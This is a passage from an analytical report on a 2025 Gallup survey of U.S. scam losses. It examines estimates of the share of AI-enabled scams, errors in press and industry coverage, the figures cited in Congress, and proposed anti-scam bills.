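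The reasoning also implies, oddly, that the fewer complaints refer to AI, the stronger the case for widespread hidden AI. If half as many complaints had referred to AI, the gap would have been larger and would have "shown" that even more victims were unaware. The case would have been strongest if no complaints had referred to AI. By the same logic, the FBI could conclude that AI is especially well hidden in complaints about goods that never arrived, since complaints that refer to AI make up less than 1% of those losses.

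Victims who don't mention AI in a complaint may still have known it was involved. To show that they didn't realise it, somebody would have to ask them.

The conclusion may still be right. The FBI attributed about $7.2 billion of the losses reported in 2025 to cryptocurrency investment scams, mostly run by the kind of Southeast Asian operation that Gressel and colleagues studied. If their interviewees were typical, scammers used a chatbot in most of the cases that make up the $8 billion, and few of the victims said so. But the evidence for this is the interviews, not the size of the gap. The argument also works only for the broadest definition of using AI, and is little help in estimating how many investors saw a deepfake without recognising it.

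### How researchers could measure the share better

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is limited systematic data on how common these harms are. Several methods could improve on a single survey question, though each would cover only some uses of AI.

The cheapest way to get a better estimate is to replace the question about "AI or a deepfake" with separate questions. A survey could ask whether the victim heard or saw someone they recognised, whether that person turned out to be an impostor, and how the victim found out. It could then ask about pictures and written messages, with "don't know" as an option each time. Victims can answer most of these questions without deciding whether AI was involved. The Australian Institute of Criminology asked about different misuses of AI separately in *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*. Tracking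 people's location and breaking into their devices or accounts were among the misuses that worried respondents most, and neither would count as a deepfake. But the published findings are mainly about what people fear, so they don't provide a better estimate of how often scammers use AI.

Follow-up interviews could test whether respondents were right about the use of AI. Gallup doesn't say how many of its 20 interviewees had reported AI or what made them think it was used. A check would also have to include people who didn't report AI, because they are the large majority and any missed cases are among them.

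Suppose interviewers examined all of the roughly 57 cases with a "yes" and a random 100 of the others. If they confirmed AI in 40 of the 57, those cases would make up 8.4% of all scams. If they also found AI in 10 of the 100, missed cases would add about 8.8%. That would put the true share at about 17%, without any guesses about sensitivity or specificity. The estimate would still be uncertain by at least five points either way, because the figure for missed cases would be based on only 10 cases. The interviewers would also need better evidence than the victim's memory.

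Saved messages are one possibility, and victims of written scams often have plenty of them, but they are hard to analyse. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) examined mobile scam messages that people had posted on Reddit. More than 95% resembled other messages in meaning but not in sentence structure, which could mean that a chatbot or a person had reworded them. Scams that try to get the recipient to reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely available, but ready-made kits for running scams were spreading at the same time. The researchers couldn't distinguish human from AI text or say how much chatbots had contributed.

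Researchers could get further with large collections than with single messages. They can measure how often detection software wrongly labels human writing as AI by testing it on scam texts from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. They can measure how often it misses AI writing by testing it on texts they generate themselves. These two error rates give the specificity and sensitivity that the correction needs. The estimate would still apply only to the messages in the collection. People who post a scam text on Reddit have usually recognised it as a scam, while Gallup's respondents were describing scams that worked.

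Recordings could do the same for voices, if enough victims had kept a voicemail or a video. Detection software would need testing on telephone-quality sound, and it might make some of the same mistakes as the victims. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people and detection systems had similar weaknesses with faked audio.

The scammers' own records would be the best source on hidden uses of AI. Police who raid a compound may find chat logs, payments for AI services and saved chatbot prompts. Some of the insiders in Gressel's study said their managers distributed such prompts. Workers also paste victims' messages into ChatGPT, so OpenAI may hold matching records. With both sets of records, investigators could count the conversations that involved a chatbot and see what it did in each. None of the studies described here has done this. The result would also depend on which scammers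 get caught, because a large compound is easier to find than one person running a fake shop.

Repeated surveys could show whether the share is rising, but only if the question stays the same. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* found that a change to the questionnaire in the survey behind Jarvis's 48% had made figures from the year to March 2023 onwards impossible to compare with earlier ones. As a result, nobody could use them to see how cyber-enabled fraud had changed since 2017.

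Asking the same question each year can still produce a misleading trend if victims get better at recognising AI or more inclined to suspect it. Suppose that in each of two years, 20% of scams use AI and 2% of victims of other scams wrongly say theirs did. If victims recognise 30% of AI scams in the first year and 60% in the second, the reported share rises from 7.6% to 13.6% even though the true share stays the same.

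Police figures have the same weakness. In the year to March 2026, the City of London Police counted 956 fraud reports in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 a year earlier. Losses in these reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. A fivefold rise in one year probably includes some real growth, but the public was also hearing much more about AI scams during that time. Checking a sample of cases each year, including some in which the victim didn't mention AI, would help to separate real growth from greater awareness.

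## How the figures were reported and used

Published accounts of the survey mostly copied its numbers correctly, but several attached them to the wrong question or the wrong group. In Congress, lawmakers and witnesses cited other loss estimates far more often than Gallup's $68 billion.

### Errors in press and industry accounts

The largest error appeared in ABA Banking Journal, a trade journal for bankers. Its *Survey finds most U.S. adults were scammed in 2025* (2026), published on 8 July, said that 68% of U.S. adults, or "more than two in three", had personally fallen for a scam in 2025. Gallup's figure is 6%. The writer may have mistaken the $68 billion for a percentage. The article also correctly gave the share of adults who had ever fallen for a scam as 24%, but that share can't be smaller than the share for a single year.

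The American Bankers Association (ABA), whose foundation helped pay for the survey, publishes *ABA Banking Journal*. The journal's corrected item, *Survey finds many U.S. adults were scammed in 2025* (2026), gives the figure as 6% and includes an apology from the editor, but the word "many" in its title still somewhat overstates that figure.

Feedzai, another funder, wrote in *What's Unifying Americans in Polarizing Times?* (2026) that 98% of adults believe scams pose "a national security threat to the country". Gallup had asked how much of a threat scams pose "to individuals in the U.S.", and someone can see a threat to individuals without seeing one to national security. The 98% also includes 32% who called the threat minor.

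Feedzai argues that they do, because international crime syndicates run many of them. This is reasonable, but Gallup's 98% is not evidence that the public agrees. The new wording also supports the post's conclusion, which calls for "national security coordination at the highest levels".

The most common mistake was applying a figure about unreported scams to all victims. Victims reported 79% of the scams to at least one organisation. In 75% of the remaining cases, or about 16% of all cases, the victim didn't think a report would help get the money back. Feedzai described "75% of victims not reporting their scam" as a critical finding. Thomson-DeVeaux, in her story for the Associated Press (AP), and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also applied the 75% to everyone scammed in 2025. Both Feedzai and the AP also reported that 55% of victims had told a bank, which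 would be impossible if 75% had told nobody.

The Russian broadcaster RT exaggerated the role of AI. In its headline, as Philippine Times printed it, RT described AI and deepfakes as "driving" a $68 billion scam epidemic. The 12% figure given in the article is far too low to support that headline. RT also wrote that the survey's authors had noted that 12% might understate the problem, but Gallup wrote only that AI may be hard to detect.

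Apart from the 75% figure, the AP's story was more careful. Thomson-DeVeaux didn't confuse personal victims with affected households, and she treated the survey as a supplement to the AP's own poll.

### The missing range

None of the five accounts compared here includes Gallup's 95% interval of $33 billion to $114 billion for its $68 billion estimate of total losses. Two of the accounts are Gallup's own. Ash refers readers to the survey methods for details of the calculation, and Gallup's press release explains it in a footnote. The other three accounts are from Feedzai, RT and ABA Banking Journal.

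Gallup put the interval in the methodology at the back of the full report, so reporters who worked from the press release or the news article would not have seen it. Some coverage also dropped the word "estimated". The press release was headed "Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025", while CPA Practice Advisor's headline was *Americans Lost $68 Billion to Scams in 2025*.

Adding one short sentence, such as "the true figure could be half or nearly twice that," would have helped readers make sense of the other totals in the news that summer, some of which fall within that range.

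### What the public wants from the government

Gallup found that 82% of adults think the government is doing too little to prevent scams, with 37% saying "definitely" and 45% "probably". Most Democrats (87%) and Republicans (76%) agreed.

The question was about preventing scammers "from reaching individuals in the U.S.", which is also the Stop Scams Alliance's main aim. It didn't cover prosecuting scammers or refunding victims. It also didn't mention drawbacks, such as genuine calls being blocked or banks holding payments for a day. The 82% is good evidence that people want more protection, but it doesn't show which measures they would accept.

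Among adults aged 60 and over, 80% called scams a major threat, compared with 51% of those under 40, although the two groups lost money at similar rates. Older people may be thinking of how much they could lose or how many scam attempts they receive. A quarter of all adults often worry that someone they care about will lose money to a scam.

Sixty-five percent of adults said they wouldn't know where to report a $5,000 scam. The AP's poll suggests that this confusion is mainly about reporting to the authorities. Thomson-DeVeaux reports that 55% of adults were extremely or very confident they would know how to report a scam to a bank or card company, but only about a quarter were as confident about reporting one to federal or state law enforcement.

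Gallup also asked respondents to choose up to three channels that would be most effective for teaching people about scams. Social media came first with 61%, followed by television or radio with 55%. Among people aged 60 and over, television or radio led with 71%, so a campaign run only on social media would miss many of the people who worry most.

### Which figures lawmakers and witnesses used

Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cited the Gallup survey's estimate of 15 million victims in a July report on fraud. They took their figures for losses from elsewhere. They gave the $15.9 billion reported to the FTC and wrote that the total rises to $196 billion when unreported losses are included.

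These numbers are not comparable. The $196 billion is the top of the FTC's range for 2024, and the $15.9 billion is for 2025. Dividing $196 billion among 15 million victims also gives an average loss of about $13,000, three times the average Gallup found.

The committee's account of who gets scammed also differs from Gallup's. It says that Americans at all income levels are equally likely to become victims, while Gallup found higher rates in lower-income households. It also notes that people with a bachelor's degree filed 37% of fraud reports, roughly their share of the population, and takes this as a sign that the risk is becoming more even. Gallup found that people without a degree were scammed more often. Both findings could be right if graduates who are scammed are more likely to report it, in which case fraud reports don't reliably show who is at risk.

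A week later, on 29 July, the Senate's committee on ageing held a hearing about AI and fraud against older people. The witnesses included a victim of an AI-enabled scam, a banking representative and a consumer advocate (Senate Special Committee on Aging, *The AI Deception Machine*, 2026). The chairman and the banking representative did not cite the Gallup survey in their prepared statements, although its 12% figure would have been relevant. Scott (2026), in *Chairman's Opening Remarks*, cited the $7.7 billion that people over 60 had reported losing.

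In *The AI Deception Machine*, Winters (2026) of the Consumer Federation of America cited Gallup for the emotional toll of scams on families. For losses, he used the FBI's complaint total and the federation's own figure of $148 billion.

Journalists also preferred other totals. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026), a September investigation by the AP and the television programme FRONTLINE, said the FTC put real losses for 2024 at close to $200 billion, but did not mention that the FTC's range started at $31.3 billion. Fortune reprinted the investigation as *'What a fool I was'* (2026), under a headline with estimates "upwards of $500 billion annually", more than four times the top of Gallup's interval.

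| Source | Reported losses | Estimated true losses |
|---|---|---|
| House Financial Services Committee | $15.9 billion | $196 billion |
| Winters | $20.9 billion | $148 billion |
| Scott | $7.7 billion (people over 60) | None given |
| Mendoza and colleagues | $15.9 billion | Close to $200 billion |

The American Bankers Association, whose foundation helped pay for the survey, has also used a higher figure than the survey's. On an undated page that asks readers to lobby Congress, it puts annual losses at $196 billion. It may have written the page before the survey came out.

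Complaint data has practical advantages over Gallup's survey. The FBI and the FTC publish figures every year and break them down by age, which suits a hearing about older people. Gallup's survey covers one year and includes too few victims to break down losses by age. These advantages don't apply to the $148 billion and $196 billion estimates, which depend on assumptions about how many losses go unreported. Advocates may also prefer a larger number, though none gave that as a reason.

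### What the hearing's figures show about AI

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the committee's senior Democrat, said in a statement collected by the website Capitol Releases that older people lost more than $350 million to AI-related scams in 2025, out of nearly $8 billion in all. That is between 4% and 5% of the reported losses, which is small given that the hearing was about an "AI deception machine", but complaints probably miss many scams that used AI.

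Winters told the committee that scam losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available, which he dated to the end of 2023. But by his own figures, percentage growth in losses reported to the FBI slowed, from 97% between 2019 and 2021 to 81% between 2021 and 2023 and 67% between 2023 and 2025. The increase in dollars was largest in the last period, and AI may have contributed to it.

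His organisation, the Consumer Federation of America, also overstated what AI added to the total when it said that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion" in 2025. That figure is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by 7.1, the same multiplier that produced the $148 billion. But the FBI's total already includes losses from the complaints it labels as AI-related, so the $6.3 billion is part of the $148 billion.

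The banks' representative was more cautious about AI, arguing in *Testimony of Paul Benda* (Benda, 2026) that generative AI is "industrializing" traditional scams, not replacing them. He described a survey of 14 large banks in which the average number of bank impersonation scams per bank rose by 150% between 2024 and 2025, to about 26,000. That figure covers scams with and without AI, and some of the rise could be because banks identified more scams.

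### Who should prevent scams and who should pay

Banks argue that they see a scam too late to stop it alone. Benda said a criminal may have been talking to the victim for days or months before the bank sees a payment. In the survey of 14 banks, social media companies took nearly two weeks on average to remove material impersonating a bank, and didn't respond to more than a fifth of removal requests. Two of the banks said 40% of calls that appeared to come from their numbers were fake.

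Benda also cited a poll of 4,456 adults that the bankers' association had commissioned. In it, 72% said banks do more than other industries to protect people from scams, and 78% supported a federal law requiring social media companies to do more against fake accounts and fraudulent adverts. In Gallup's survey, however, only 34% of those who had reported a scam to a bank were satisfied with the outcome.

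None of Benda's eight recommendations would make banks repay customers who were tricked into sending money to scammers. One would protect banks and other companies from lawsuits if they in good faith shared information about suspected fraud or delayed a suspicious payment. This could help banks stop more scams, but customers would have less recourse when a bank wrongly delayed their payments.

Consumer advocates put more of the responsibility on technology companies. The Consumer Federation of America says platforms profit from scam adverts, citing a Reuters report on internal Meta documents. In them, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Winters also blames AI companies for selling powerful tools with little regard for foreseeable harm.

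Adverts matter in this dispute because a platform can check who is buying one before anybody sees it, which is harder to do with private messages. One of Gallup's interviewees had assumed that Facebook checked the companies behind its sponsored adverts.

Technology companies can also fairly say that much of a scam can happen outside any one platform. Another interviewee asked about an item on Facebook Marketplace, and the seller sent him a link to a different website, where the rest of the scam took place. The House Financial Services Committee says that social media companies face "structural challenges" but are working against scammers, and cites a partnership between Meta and British banks. It also credits telephone companies with introducing tools to block and report suspicious messages.

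Feedzai, which sells fraud software, wants banks, technology companies, telephone companies and government to share information so that they can stop scams earlier. It would probably benefit from such a system. Sharing information could help with scams that move between companies, but it doesn't settle who pays when the system fails.

At present, the victim usually bears the loss. Mendoza and colleagues interviewed 58 people who had lost money to online scams, and only one had recovered any of it, through a settlement with her bank. Their losses ranged from several thousand dollars to $4 million, far more than most victims in Gallup's survey lost, so the interviews don't show how often people recover smaller amounts. The investigation found that the US lags behind some other countries in holding banks and social media companies responsible.

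The argument for making companies repay scam losses is that they would then have a financial reason to prevent them. But if only banks had to pay, platforms and telephone companies would have no such reason, and banks might refuse more genuine payments. Gallup's report gives no results on who the public thinks should repay victims, so neither side can cite the survey as evidence of public support.

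Some victims also owe tax on the money they lost. Before 2018, they could sometimes deduct the losses from their taxable income, but a 2017 tax law ended this for many common scams. Susan Bivins, a retired nurse, told the AP and FRONTLINE that she had emptied her retirement accounts and sent more than $200,000 to a man posing as a federal agent. Withdrawals from these accounts can count as income, and she then received an $80,000 tax bill.

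### Bills and executive action

Lawmakers have proposed several bills that deal with different parts of the problem:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| National Strategy for Combating Scams Act | Require the FBI to develop a national strategy |
| ReportScams.gov Act | Create one federal website for reporting scams |
| SCAM Act | Require platforms to verify advertisers and investigate reported adverts within 72 hours |
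| GUARD Act | Let police use existing federal grants to investigate fraud against older people |
| Tax Relief for Fraud Victims Act | Let victims deduct their losses from taxable income again |
| Senior Chatbot Protection Act | Require companies to tell people when they are talking to AI |
| Aging with Artificial Intelligence Act | Commission a study of how older people use AI and the risks they face |

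The survey didn't prompt the proposed national strategy or the ReportScams.gov Act. Senators had proposed the strategy by December 2025, before Gallup began collecting answers, and the summary from Senator Mark Kelly's office, *National Strategy for Combating Scams Act of 2025* (2025), relies on reported losses of more than $12 billion. Senators Maggie Hassan and Rick Scott introduced the *ReportScams.gov Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 15 June, ten days before the AP published the first survey results. The summary from Hassan's office, also titled *ReportScams.gov Act*, uses the FBI's complaint total and a different survey.

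Gallup found that most adults don't know where to report a scam, which supports the reasoning behind the reporting website. But the FBI and the FTC already have websites for this, so a new one would help only if people heard about it. It would also have to address victims' doubts that reporting does any good. According to Scott, the website would automatically pass each report to the relevant federal and state agencies, which could save victims from filing the same complaint several times.

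Banks and consumer advocates both support the SCAM Act, though they disagree about much else. Gallup's data give only a rough idea of how many scams the Act could prevent, because respondents could classify a fake shop's advert as either a social media post or a website purchase.

The chatbot bill would probably do less against scammers, though Winters called it "absolutely a positive step forward", according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced to Protect Seniors*. A scammer who copies a chatbot's reply into a text message already knows that AI wrote it, and even if the AI company told the scammer so every time, the victim would see only the text message.

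The GUARD Act is aimed at investigations. *Taking on Cyber Scams*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that police could use the Act's grants to hire and train staff, buy software and appoint someone to work with banks. This would help with the large losses that dominate the national totals, though many of the criminals are abroad, beyond the reach of local police.

President Trump's 2026 executive order on cybercrime, fraud and foreign scam centres also came before the survey's release, since the FBI mentioned it in its annual report in April. The House Financial Services Committee credits two 2025 orders with directing agencies to remove barriers to working together against fraud. The committee still wants a single federal task force and a merger of more than a dozen complaint systems. The bankers' association proposes a permanent office under the president, with a Senate-confirmed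 director.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any of these bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.
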